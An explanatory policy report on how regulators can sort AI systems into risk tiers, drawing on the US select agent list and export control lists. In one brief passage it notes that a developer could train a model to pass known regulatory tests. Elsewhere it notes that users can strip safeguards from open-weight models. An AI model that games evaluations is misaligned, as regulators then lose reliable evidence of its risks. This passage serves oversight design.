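# How regulators can draw risk tiers across very different AI systems

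## What a risk tier is and why AI systems are hard to sort

A risk tier is a group of systems that carry the same legal duties because regulators judge them similarly risky. Tiers let a government impose heavy obligations on a few dangerous systems without burdening the rest. They have become common in the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, bans some AI systems, sets requirements for others and leaves many more largely unregulated.

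The hard part is deciding which tier each system belongs in, because AI systems pose very different dangers. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) points out that the term AI covers programs that play games, write text, make fake videos, predict the structure of proteins and diagnose eye disease.

### The parts of a tier

A tier has five parts: the thing classified, the trigger, the cut-off, the duties attached, and the authority that may change any of these. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives a simple example from US banking law. The thing classified is a bank, and the trigger, the fact that puts it in a tier, is its total assets. The cut-off, the value at which the higher tier begins, is $250 billion. Above it, the Federal Reserve supervises the bank more closely. Congress can change the rule, and in 2018 it raised the cut-off from $50 billion.

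A trigger can be a purpose rather than a number. Under the AI Act, for example, using a system for a listed purpose can be enough to put it in the high-risk tier. Because this kind of trigger has no numerical cut-off, disputes are about what the wording of the list covers.

Higher tiers usually carry heavier duties. The German Data Ethics Commission, a government advisory body, proposed five levels, and *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) uses them as its model of a risk-based scheme. Systems with negligible potential for harm face no special measures. The next levels bring transparency obligations, then official approval before use, then a live connection that lets supervisors watch the system at all times. The top level is a full or partial ban. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) stresses that such responses should be written down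 before any system reaches the relevant tier, since this forces people to say in advance how much risk they will accept.

Who sets the risk levels is a political matter. Caputo and colleagues observed in mid-2025 that AI companies were setting the levels themselves where regulators had not stepped in, and argued that governments and public deliberation should set them instead. The AI Act gives part of this power to the European Commission, the EU's executive. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains that the Commission may add a use to the high-risk list if it poses a risk at least equal to that of uses already listed. *The California Report* recommends a wider power for officials who maintain such a scheme, letting them replace the metric as well as adjust its threshold.

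The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Measuring that risk directly, instead of relying on triggers, is difficult because the result depends on which event one picks, as Gasiola and colleagues show. Suppose an AI service has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm each time someone uses it, and people use it ten million times a year. The probability of harm from a single use is negligible, but the expected number of harms over the year is ten, and if the uses are independent, the chance of at least one is above 99.99%.

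Severity is no easier to estimate, because lost privacy or an unfair trial can't be measured in a unit the way lost money can. Even when the probability and severity of each harm are known, someone must decide how to combine them. The textbook method multiplies the two for each harm and adds up the results, but a very improbable catastrophe can then score the same as a common nuisance. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for the calculation in the Act's impact assessment or in the Commission's later guidelines. Lawmakers therefore rely on proxies, which are easily measured facts that stand in for the risk.

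### Models, applications and agents

Choosing what to classify requires some vocabulary, because several different things go by the name of AI.

A *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, usually in a way it has learned from data. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters, to improve its outputs. A *general-purpose model* can do many tasks, and developers can build it into many products.

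*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). People write it as a power of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by twenty-five zeros. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and largest stage of training a general-purpose model takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, which takes less computation and more human labour.

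An *application* combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window, a filter for harmful content or access to the web. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is an application that runs on several models. An application and its underlying model often come from different firms. A shop may commission a customer service chatbot that runs on a model from an AI company the shop has never dealt with. If the chatbot misleads customers, the fault may lie in the model, in the instructions the chatbot's builder wrote or in how the shop uses it, and a tier that covers only one of these will miss faults in the other two.

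*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an *agent* as an AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its surroundings, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. Developers make an agent by giving a model tools, memory and software that lets it work in a loop. The same model can therefore do more without being retrained, and tests of the model alone may reveal little about what the agent can do.

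An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it on their own machines, study it and alter it, which helps researchers and firms that cannot afford to train a model themselves. But the developer cannot recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards without anyone seeing. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the skill. A dangerous ability that only a few companies have this year may therefore be free to download next year.

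### Function, capability and deployment context

Regulators have three main candidates for the basis of an AI tier.

*Function* is what a system does. For example, a law can define facial recognition as the automatic processing of images of faces to identify or categorise people, and then attach duties to every system that does this. Such definitions are fairly easy to write and check. They work less well for a general-purpose model, which has no single function until somebody gives it one.

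*Capability* is what a system could do, whether or not anyone has asked it to. One example is finding flaws in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This skill is dual-use because a company can use it to repair its programs and a criminal can use it to break into them. Capability is only one part of risk. Caputo and colleagues note that the threat also depends on who might misuse a system, how skilled they are and what defences they would meet, and that governments are better placed than AI companies to know some of this.

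*Deployment context* is where a system is used and on whom. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so the same software can be banned or allowed depending on its purpose and setting. Context also includes the larger process a system is part of. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that a model that looks low-risk on its own can produce high-risk outcomes once an organisation connects it to a longer chain of decisions.

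These bases overlap, and a rule can combine them. Schuett recommends combining them, though his categories differ slightly: how a system is made, what it is used for and what it can do. His example is a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that were trained on labelled examples. Each added condition narrows the rule, but it also adds a fact that officials must establish and companies can dispute.

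### Two errors and three failures

A line between tiers can be what lawyers call under-inclusive, meaning it misses dangerous systems, or over-inclusive, meaning it catches harmless ones. Schuett shows that common definitions of AI have both problems. Some define AI as a system that achieves its goals. Taken literally, that leaves out a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, even though a safety regulator should worry about such a car. A rule for every system that learns by trial and reward would catch programs that only play games.

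Better drafting removes only some of these mistakes. Most risks rise gradually, while a tier begins at a definite point, so some systems just below the line will be hardly safer than those just above it. Lowering the cut-off catches more dangerous systems but also more harmless ones. Caputo and colleagues would add a safety buffer, so that a borderline system goes into the higher tier. They would make the buffer larger where measurement is poor and where the possible harm is severe. This means more false alarms and fewer misses, which seems sensible when the risk is a pandemic but not when it is junk email.

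Mökander and colleagues want a classification to fit its purpose, be simple and remain stable over time. A yes-or-no test is easy to apply, but they expect it to be coarse and to cover too many systems or too few. Schemes that weigh many features, such as the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which looks at context, data, model and output, can fit each case more closely. They also take more work and judgement to apply.

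Even a well-placed line can fail later, and three kinds of failure recur.

*Obsolescence* occurs when technology changes and a tier's definition no longer matches the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI improvements used to come mainly from larger models and more computation in initial training, but since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer. A rule that counts only the operations in initial training would miss those gains.

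*Evasion* occurs when someone builds, describes or splits a risky system so that it falls outside the tier. Both Paz and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warn of this. Paz argues from the theory of complex systems and does not count cases, so he shows that evasion is plausible but not how common it is. Companies have an incentive to evade because a lower tier costs less. Gasiola and colleagues describe one inconspicuous method, in which a company that estimates the probability of harm only from the incidents it has recorded can keep few records, observe no harm and report a probability of zero.

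*Overbreadth* occurs when a tier covers many harmless systems or activities. Sometimes the drafters defined the tier too broadly. It can also develop over time if a cut-off stays fixed while ordinary developers begin using larger training runs, so that a tier meant for a handful of exceptional models gradually fills with routine ones. Regulators then spend their time on paperwork from companies that pose little danger.

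### Two older lists

Governments had to sort dangerous technologies long before AI, and two of their methods come up often in debates about it.

A *control list* is an official list of goods, software and technology that need a licence to export. The United States has the Commerce Control List, and the EU has its own. Many listed items are dual-use, such as machine tools that can make car parts or missile parts. Entries often set a threshold on a technical measure, so a product above it needs a licence and a slightly weaker one may not. People who write AI rules look to these lists because officials have spent decades setting numerical thresholds for technologies that keep improving, including computers.

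The *select agent list* is the US government's list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly regulate their possession, use and transfer. Laboratories have extra security duties if they keep agents in Tier 1, the subset that the government considers most dangerous. The list is an attractive model for AI policy because it is a working tiered scheme for hazardous things that scientists still need to study. The comparison is limited because an AI system, unlike a pathogen or toxin, can gain new abilities when someone connects it to a web browser, and a company could release it under another name to avoid the list.

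### Six example systems

The six systems in the table are invented. They differ in size, openness, purpose and setting, so it is hard to design one classification scheme that suits them all.

| System | What it does | Known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier general-purpose model | Answers questions, writes text and code, and serves as the basis for other products | Its developer used 8 × 10^25 operations to train it and has very large revenue |
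| Small open-weight model | Handles text and code; anyone can download and alter it | Its developer used 3 × 10^24 operations to train it; it scores high on cyber tests, which measure skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Protein design model | Proposes new proteins | It learned from biological sequences |
| CV-screening tool | Assesses job applicants from their CVs | Its maker bought in the underlying model |
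| Medical imaging component | Analyses scans | It forms part of a medical device |
| Spam filter | Separates unwanted email from the rest | It works only on email |

"Frontier" has no fixed meaning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies the word to general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of tests is at most a year behind the best. By that definition, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because others overtake it. The frontier model in the table took about 27 times as much computation to train as the small open-weight one.

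The protein design model is what the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls a biological design tool, a system that trains on biological data and helps design new proteins or other biological agents. The table gives no training compute for it or for the last three systems. Regulators will often lack this figure too. For example, the maker of the CV-screening tool may not know how much computation went into the model it bought, because many developers publish little about how they build their models.

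## How the US select agent list sorts pathogens

The select agent list is a tiering scheme based on the names of organisms and toxins. A laboratory that holds a listed organism or toxin must follow the rules whatever work it plans, so most of the judgement goes into deciding what to list. Wells, Grisham and Parker, in *Trimming tiers* (2025), count 46 entries on the first list, from 1996, and 79 by 2008.

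### Getting onto the list

Congress set the present criteria in 2002, a few months after someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), must consider how exposure to an agent affects human health, how contagious the agent is and how it spreads, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. HHS may also add other criteria. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the official notice of the latest changes, lists the more detailed factors HHS used, including the share of patients who die, stability in the air, ease of production and the burden on hospitals. An agent belongs on the list if it could pose a "severe threat" to public health and safety. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) keeps its own list for threats to animals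 and plants, and the two departments share responsibility for organisms that threaten both people and animals.

Government experts assess the agents. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) describes a standing committee of federal employees from health, agriculture, homeland security and defence agencies. The committee advises HHS, which takes public comments on a proposal before making the decision.

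*Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* (2022) describes an attempt, funded by the Department of Homeland Security, to make the scoring more systematic. The researchers gathered evidence on 73 pathogens, some listed and some not, and scored each from 0 to 10 on 15 criteria. Thirteen experts ranked the criteria by importance. They disagreed on several, so the researchers sorted the criteria into three groups with weights of 3, 2 and 1. They multiplied each score by its weight and added the results into two subtotals, one for how easily an attacker could produce and spread the organism and one for how much harm would follow.

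The results agreed with most official decisions. But the researchers found no natural gap between select agents and the rest, and some organisms scored close to any line they drew. To choose a line, they invented four organisms that plainly should not qualify, such as one that cannot infect humans but otherwise scores as high as possible. They rejected any weighting that put one of these above the line and tried thousands of others. With one grouping of the criteria, 20 pathogens qualified every time, six more qualified in over 45% of trials, and only two others ever qualified. AI regulators could run the same check. If a formula put the spam filter from the table of example systems in a high tier because so many people rely on it, regulators would need to change the formula.

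Pathogens with few known cases were harder to score. Six of the 73 had fewer than ten known human cases, and doctors tend to publish the severe ones, which inflates the apparent death rate. The researchers lowered the scores of such pathogens. CDC had done the opposite in 2012, when it listed Lujo virus because of its 80% death rate and its resemblance to viruses already on the list, although only five cases were known. Regulators face the same choice with a new AI system that looks dangerous but has little history of use.

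### Tier 1 and its duties

For years the list had only one level. The White House's *Executive Order 13546* (2010) set the policy that security should match each agent's risk. It required HHS and USDA to create a Tier 1 for the agents that carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and could cause mass casualties or devastate the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence.

A federal panel scored all 82 agents and toxins then on the list against 20 criteria, according to the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2011). Some of the criteria, which Wells and colleagues reprint, concern the organism itself, such as the dose that causes illness. Others concern outside circumstances, such as how easily someone could obtain a sample, how quickly doctors could diagnose and treat the disease, and what it would cost to make a contaminated building safe. In 2012 CDC put 11 agents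 and toxins in Tier 1, including Ebola virus, the smallpox viruses and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and USDA added two animal viruses to the tier. CDC also shortened the main list, removing or exempting 13 entries and adding three.

The eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the government's online text of the rules, lists laboratories' duties as of August 2026. A laboratory must register before holding a select agent. The registration lasts at most three years and covers one site, named agents and named activities. The laboratory must appoint an official responsible for compliance, write security and biosafety plans, and run a drill every year. Tier 1 agents also require protection against intruders and the laboratory's own staff. Smallpox has further rules that amount to a third tier.

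| | Every registered laboratory | Tier 1 adds | Smallpox adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Government background check and approval for each person with access | The laboratory's own suitability check before access, then continuing monitoring | Top Secret clearance for unescorted access |
| Barriers | Locked storage, away from public areas | At least three security barriers | At least four, including a perimeter fence |
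| Response | Procedures for reporting theft, loss or release | Intrusion alarms, and responders within 15 minutes or barriers that hold until they arrive | Trained guards on site at all times |

Some experiments need separate approval. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of what the programme can teach AI regulators, gives the example of making a listed organism resistant to a drug when this could make the disease harder to control. This requirement depends on the activity, and it covers work that could make an organism more dangerous than the version the experts assessed.

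### Why a dangerous organism may not need the strictest laboratory

An organism's place on the list is separate from the containment level of the laboratory that handles it. Containment protects staff and the public from accidents, whereas the select agent rules are mainly meant to keep weapons material from people who would misuse it. US biosafety guidance has four containment levels, and the fourth is for pathogens with high death rates and no known treatment or prevention. Every level 4 pathogen is a select agent, but so are many pathogens that need less containment. The National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, notes in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) that anthrax is among the greatest security threats yet needs only level 2 or 3.

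The guidance bases the containment level on the work as well as the organism, and the eCFR requires a biosafety plan that fits the agent's risk "given its intended use". A small diagnostic test and an experiment that sprays bacteria into the air call for different precautions even when the bacteria are the same. AI rules could similarly separate how well a company guards a model's weights against theft from how much freedom it gives an AI agent built on that model.

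### Weakened strains and small amounts

A list of names would be too broad without exceptions, because scientists often work with attenuated strains, which cause little or no disease. A laboratory can send HHS a written request to exclude such a strain, with scientific evidence that it poses no severe threat. HHS publishes the exclusions it grants, so others can use them. An exclusion ends if anyone restores or increases the strain's ability to cause disease.

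Researchers can hold small amounts of listed toxins without registering. The limit is 1 milligram for botulinum neurotoxin and 1,000 milligrams for ricin. HHS sets these limits by comparing lethal doses and using Department of Homeland Security models of how much an attacker would need. In 2024 this led it to raise the limit for conotoxins, a group of paralysing toxins, from 100 to 200 milligrams. The limit applies to everything under one lead researcher's control at any time, so dividing a stock among several freezers does not raise it. Anyone who passes on a small amount must still record who received it and why they need it.

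When a laboratory cannot tell which category its material falls into, the stricter rule applies. Monkeypox virus has two main variants, and HHS regulates only the more dangerous one. Many tests cannot tell them apart, so a sample of unknown variant counts as a select agent. But a diagnostic laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample can generally stay exempt from the regulations if it secures the material, reports it, and destroys it or transfers it to a registered laboratory within seven days.

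### The two-yearly review

The law requires HHS to review the list at least every two years, but the latest review took nearly five. HHS asked for comments in March 2020, and its expert committee met seven times that year, but HHS didn't formally propose changes until January 2024. The changes took effect in January 2025.

HHS and USDA removed three species of *Brucella*, African horse sickness virus and a plant pathogen from the list (Federal Select Agent Program, *2025 SA Grams*, 2025). *Brucella* infects livestock and sometimes people, but it seldom kills people or spreads between them, and antibiotics work against it. Of the 335 comments HHS received in 2020, 325 supported removing at least one of the three species. USDA's animal and plant health service, APHIS (2024), expected the removals to help research on vaccines and diagnostic tests.

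HHS moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 even though nine of the ten comments on it opposed the move. It cited the virus's death rate of 40% to 100% and how easily it spreads between people. The change added little burden because every laboratory registered for Nipah was already registered for another Tier 1 agent.

HHS kept the bacteria that produce botulinum neurotoxin in Tier 1, even though it agreed that they did not meet the Tier 1 standard. Under the 2022 study's scoring, they would not have been select agents at all. But the toxin itself is in Tier 1, and moving the bacteria down would have forced laboratories to apply different rules to different steps of one experiment. HHS accepted a less accurate tier so that people could follow the rules. The same problem would arise if an AI model and a product built on it were in different tiers.

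The list also still includes some doubtful entries. In 2020 HHS asked whether to remove the bacteria that cause Q fever and epidemic typhus, along with a weakened anthrax strain used in vaccines. The scoring study placed all three outside the select agent range, yet the eCFR still listed them in August 2026.

### The case for an easier way out

Tier 1 has changed only twice since 2012, and both changes were additions. Wells and colleagues attribute this to the lack of published criteria for moving an agent out of Tier 1 or off the list. They argue that listing makes research expensive, so scientists choose other organisms and the evidence that might justify removal never appears. Their example is plague, which past weapons programmes studied but sanitation and medicine now control well.

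A literature review of every select agent examined what sets Tier 1 apart. Treatments exist for 73% of Tier 1 agents but only 13% of the others, and vaccines have been developed for 73% of Tier 1 agents and 38% of the others. People have tried to make weapons from 80% of Tier 1 agents and 52% of the others. Spread from one host to another was about equally common in both groups.

These results are surprising at first, because a treatable disease should be less attractive as a weapon. Perhaps governments paid for treatments because they already feared these agents, but the comparison cannot show whether this is why. The percentages are also rough, because Tier 1 has only 15 agents. The results are still consistent with the complaint that medical progress seldom moves an agent to a lower tier.

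Wells and colleagues propose publishing target values for the main risk criteria, such as how well a treatment works, and prioritizing experiments that could meet them. An agent that met its targets would be reassessed. They point to the US endangered species list, where officials use the same criteria to add and remove species. The proposal would give scientists a reason to study the worst agents. It would need care where an attacker could breed an organism to resist the new treatment, a danger the Tier 1 criteria already include. A similar AI rule would state in advance what evidence moves a system to a lower tier.

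### What the programme has achieved

About 300 organisations held registrations in 2016. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that officials suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, all for serious violations. They also credit the programme with stopping about ten hazardous experiments by late 2021, though the detailed figures they cite show eight. Between 2014 and 2021, laboratories sent in 113 requests for experiments that might need special approval. Twenty needed it, and officials refused eight.

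Officials have clearly used their powers, but no one knows how many thefts or accidents they prevented. Wells and colleagues note that there is no mechanism for measuring whether the rules reduce risk. Anderson-Samways and Acharya also interviewed three former CDC officials, all of whom thought registration was effective. Their opinions are informed, but they used to work for the regulator. One of them, now at a regulated laboratory, said a researcher there faced a year's wait for registration.

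### Organisms that nobody has made yet

The main weakness of a list of names is that it leaves out new organisms. The rules do cover some genetic engineering. A modified select agent is still a select agent, and so is genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. HHS has also listed hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. But all of these provisions depend on pathogens that officials already know. If a laboratory made an unlisted virus more dangerous, the programme would not cover it until officials added it to the list, which can take years. The SARS epidemic ended in 2003, CDC proposed listing the virus in 2009, and the listing took effect in 2012.

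In 2006 a federal advisory board suggested studying whether regulators could judge an organism by its genes instead of its name. The National Research Council took up the question in its 2010 report, which distinguished classifying a genetic sequence from predicting what an organism with that sequence would do. Classifying means deciding whether the sequence is close enough to a known organism to share its name. The council thought this was feasible. Officials would list the parts that a complete select agent must have and decide how similar each part must be to the original. The council ruled out predicting an organism's behavior from an unfamiliar sequence for the foreseeable future.

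The council gave two main reasons. Whether an organism causes disease depends on how many of its proteins work together inside a host and in a particular environment, and by 2010 scientists had designed very few new proteins of any kind. Select agent status also depends on things outside the genome, such as whether treatments exist and how the public would react. The council concluded that experience with an organism was the only reliable guide to its danger. It also warned that a tool for predicting which sequences are dangerous would help people design them.

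Part of this is out of date because biological design tools now propose new proteins and, as HHS acknowledged in 2024, building dangerous agents from synthetic DNA is getting easier. The distinction between classifying and predicting is still useful for AI. Officials can compare a new model with known ones by its size or training compute, but they cannot tell from that exactly what it can do. Unlike biologists, who cannot deliberately infect people with a new virus to see what happens, they can test a model before its release.

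The National Research Council defended the list as "appropriately backwards-looking" because its purpose is to keep known weapons material away from criminals. Anderson-Samways and Acharya call the same feature a major failing because the worst biological catastrophes could come from engineered pathogens. A list can serve its purpose well without addressing that risk.

According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, Canada requires a licence for anyone who does potentially dangerous pathogen research, even if the organism is new. Applicants must assess the risks of planning the work, doing it and sharing the results, and explain how they will control those risks. Canada also keeps a list of known dangerous pathogens, which have stricter rules. The United States has separate policies on engineered pathogens, but in 2023 they applied only to institutions with federal funding.

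The Canadian approach catches unlisted work, but it relies on good risk assessments, and experts disagree about how dangerous a pathogen that nobody has made would be. That may be one reason the United States has not adopted it. Federal advisers recommended exploring a "risk-based" approach in a report published by ASPR (2015), the HHS office for emergency preparedness. Eight years later, Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that no such reform had taken effect. When a member of the public raised the idea again in the latest review, HHS replied that the law requires a list, but that it might consider more tiers in the next review.

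### How far the comparison with AI holds

Anderson-Samways and Acharya's first lesson for AI is that a licence can cover research and development as well as the finished product, while exempting low-risk work. Select agents are dangerous as soon as a laboratory has them, and a powerful model could likewise be stolen or leaked before release. Their second lesson is to combine fixed requirements for known hazards with case-by-case assessment of the rest, as Canada does. Where the risk is too uncertain to assess, they suggest slowing or pausing development, or using several independent safeguards so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them.

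They also think the programme shows that government inspectors can oversee difficult technical work, but they expect AI experts to be harder to hire. They warn that a developer could train a model to pass a known test, so regulators may need to keep some tests secret and change them often. They acknowledge that AI experts already favoured some of these lessons, and that the programme only illustrates them.

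The comparison between pathogens and AI models is weakest on copying. The select agent rules work best when they track known stocks moving between registered laboratories. Pathogens are already hard to track this way because they reproduce and many occur in nature. The National Research Council contrasts them with nuclear material, which inspectors can measure and detect from a distance. Still, someone who steals a vial needs skill and equipment to grow and spread the pathogen, while someone who copies a model's weights needs only suitable computers. An inventory wouldn't reveal the copying because the original weights would still be there.

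Many of the Tier 1 security requirements could therefore carry over to a model whose developer keeps the weights private. The developer could vet staff, limit access and watch for intruders. These measures would not help with the small open-weight model in the table, since anyone can already download it.

Exclusions for safer versions are also harder to apply to AI models. Restoring a weakened pathogen takes laboratory work, and the person doing it would become subject to the rules. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards without the regulator knowing, so the regulator would have to test the model without those safeguards before placing it in a lower tier because of them.

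Listing by name is also harder for AI models than for viruses. An international committee of scientists names viruses, and the names usually last for years. AI companies name their own models and may change a model without renaming it. Officials could list the small open-weight model by name, but they would then have to say how much someone must alter a copy before it counts as a different model. The National Research Council raised the same question of similarity about genetic sequences, and for AI it would come up every time a user modified a listed model.

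The last difficulty is that AI changes quickly. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a year or less. If officials reviewed AI systems as slowly as they last reviewed select agents, a model with a dangerous ability could be free to download for years before its tier changed.

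## How export control lists draw lines, and attempts to list AI

Export control lists mostly describe products by what they can do, unlike the select agent list, which identifies agents by name. A new computer is controlled as soon as it matches the description, whatever its maker calls it. This approach would suit AI models, whose names are a poor guide to what they are, but only if drafters can find the right description.

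### One entry taken apart

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, maintains the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a code. In 4A003, the entry for powerful computers, the 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment. Other letters stand for test and production gear, materials, software, and "technology", which means the know-how needed to develop, produce or use an item. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* gives the text as of August 2026.

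The main part of the entry covers digital computers whose "Adjusted Peak Performance" exceeds 70 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). BIS prescribes how to calculate this technical parameter. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the number of 64-bit additions and multiplications the processor can do per cycle by the number of cycles per second. The exporter then multiplies the result by 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, or by 0.3 for any other kind, and adds up the results for all the processors.

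Suppose a processor does 32 such operations per cycle and runs at three billion cycles per second. Its raw speed is 0.096 teraflops, and its weighted speed is 0.0288 if it is not a vector processor. A computer would need 2,431 of them to cross the threshold, but only 811 vector processors of the same raw speed. The speeds of processors that communicate only over an ordinary local network aren't added together.

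The choice of parameter depends on which uses the drafters fear. BIS adopted this formula in 2006 because the previous one gave too much weight to calculations on short numbers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). BIS wanted to focus on the specialised high-end machines that mattered most for national security. Under the new formula, a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers scores zero. AI training relies mostly on shorter numbers, so the formula undercounts the machines that matter most for AI. BIS covers those machines through another entry, 4A090, which is based on the chips inside a computer.

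Exporters could otherwise avoid a limit on whole computers by shipping them in pieces, so the entry also covers electronic assemblies "specially designed" or modified to combine processors into a machine above the limit. Roughly, a part is specially designed if its makers gave it the properties that let the product reach the controlled performance. It does not count as specially designed if it has the same function and form as a part that manufacturers already use in an uncontrolled product.

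Exclusion notes then narrow the entry. One exempts assemblies made for a product family whose largest version stays within the limit. Another gives a computer inside other equipment the same classification as that equipment, if the computer is essential to the equipment but is not its principal element. A computer inside a hospital scanner is therefore classed with the scanner. Under a similar rule for AI, the medical imaging component listed in the table of example systems would be in the same tier as the device that contains it.

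A computer that meets the description does not always need a licence. The entry gives reasons for control, such as national security, crime control and anti-terrorism, and the exporter looks up each reason on a chart of countries. A licence exception then lets exporters send some items in 4A003 without a licence if the shipment is worth no more than $5,000, but it does not apply to computers above 70 weighted teraflops. A different exception allows those computers to go to certain countries.

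Computers scoring from 0.0128 to 70 fall into a middle tier under a milder entry, 4A994, and need no licence for most destinations. Products that fit no entry are labelled EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and usually need no licence either. The middle tier spans a more than 5,000-fold range in performance, so BIS has reserved its stricter controls for the most powerful computers.

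### From a shared list to national ones

If only one country controls an item, foreign competitors usually make the sale instead. Much of the US list therefore comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 countries that agree by consensus on a common list of arms and dual-use items. The agreement is not legally binding. Each member writes the entries into its own law and decides which exports to license.

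The copying is often close, but it can be slow. The US Sensitive List, which covers a more tightly watched subset of items, takes its descriptions directly from Wassenaar's list, as CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 774* shows. Wassenaar members agreed a set of changes in December 2021. The United States adopted four of them in August 2022 and the rest in February 2023, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security rule (2023).

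Control lists can contain mistakes. In *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations*, the Bureau of Industry and Security updated its list to match a new version of the international missile control list and also corrected an entry that had wrongly covered standalone altitude chambers, which are test equipment.

A shared control list for AI would need agreement among countries that disagree on many other issues. Russia belongs to Wassenaar and can block consensus, while China, a leading producer of open-weight models, is not a member. The United States can act alone but generally seeks multilateral agreement first, according to *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, a lawyer's post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

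### Catching what the list leaves out

A catch-all control covers unlisted items based on their use or recipient. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the US versions to the early 1990s, when officials worried that widely available goods could help a weapons programme. Exporters need a licence for any US-origin item they know will help develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missiles.

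"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and an exporter is not excused by avoiding the facts. Under official guidance, exporters should also look for warning signs and resolve them before shipping. Even if the exporter knows of no danger, BIS can send an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular transaction needs a licence. The exporter cannot ship until BIS grants one.

Other rules cover the conduct of US citizens, residents and companies wherever they are. An American who used a freely downloaded foreign model to help someone build a biological weapon could break these rules even though no one controls the model. The rules could therefore still apply to Americans who use the small open-weight model in the table, whose spread export licences can no longer stop. CSET suggests that the government could use such controls where it cannot define clear technical thresholds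 for AI.

These rules have large gaps. CSET notes that they do not cover unlisted AI work when nobody knows of a link to weapons, activity wholly inside the United States with no foreigners involved, or foreigners abroad using items outside US jurisdiction. The knowledge test also suits a firm that sells a few machine tools, and can ask where each one is going, better than an AI company with millions of users. The AI company may see only requests that each look harmless.

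BIS can also attach a knowledge test to items already on the list. In November 2026 it required a licence for advanced AI chips when the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that will supply substantial computing power to companies based in Macau or in certain countries of concern. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, because they pose less of a security threat. Whether a chip needs a licence can therefore depend on the work its buyer does for others.

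The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a ban based on purpose with a list of chemicals. The list has three schedules, which rank chemicals by danger and by how much legitimate industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains chemicals such as sarin, which have little or no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that is also used in inks and dyes. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War weapon that factories now use in large quantities to make plastics. Chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 are mainly subject to declarations, inspections and trade restrictions.

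The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban also covers chemicals that its schedules don't list. The treaty defines any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. Chlorine is on no schedule because water treatment and industry need so much of it, but filling a bomb with it is illegal. Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, and the ban still binds a chemist who invents a nerve agent that no schedule lists. AI rules could use tiers in the same way, to decide which developers must report and accept inspections, with a separate ban on harmful purposes in every tier.

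### Placing the line for computers

In the 1990s, US officials had to decide how powerful a computer could be before its export needed a licence. *Building on the Basics*, a study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart published by Stanford University's centre for international security, tested whether the controls still had a sound basis. Its method sets two bounds.

The lower bound is the performance of the best computers whose spread governments can no longer control. A computer is hard to control when it is small and cheap, when dealers sell thousands of them, or when buyers can get an equivalent from a country that doesn't take part in the controls. The upper bound is the performance that important military applications need. The cut-off must lie between the two. If there is no gap between them, the control has no basis, because foreign buyers can already get enough computing power for every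 application the government wants to protect.

Suppose governments cannot control computers that score below 5, and three military applications need scores of 3, 12 and 40. Export controls cannot restrict the first application, because anyone can buy a computer that runs it. A cut-off between 5 and 12 restricts the other two. A cut-off of 6 leaves a wider safety margin than 11 but burdens more ordinary sales. If the uncontrollable level rises to 15, controls can no longer restrict the second application, and the cut-off must move to between 15 and 40. If the level rises above 40, controls cannot restrict any of the three.

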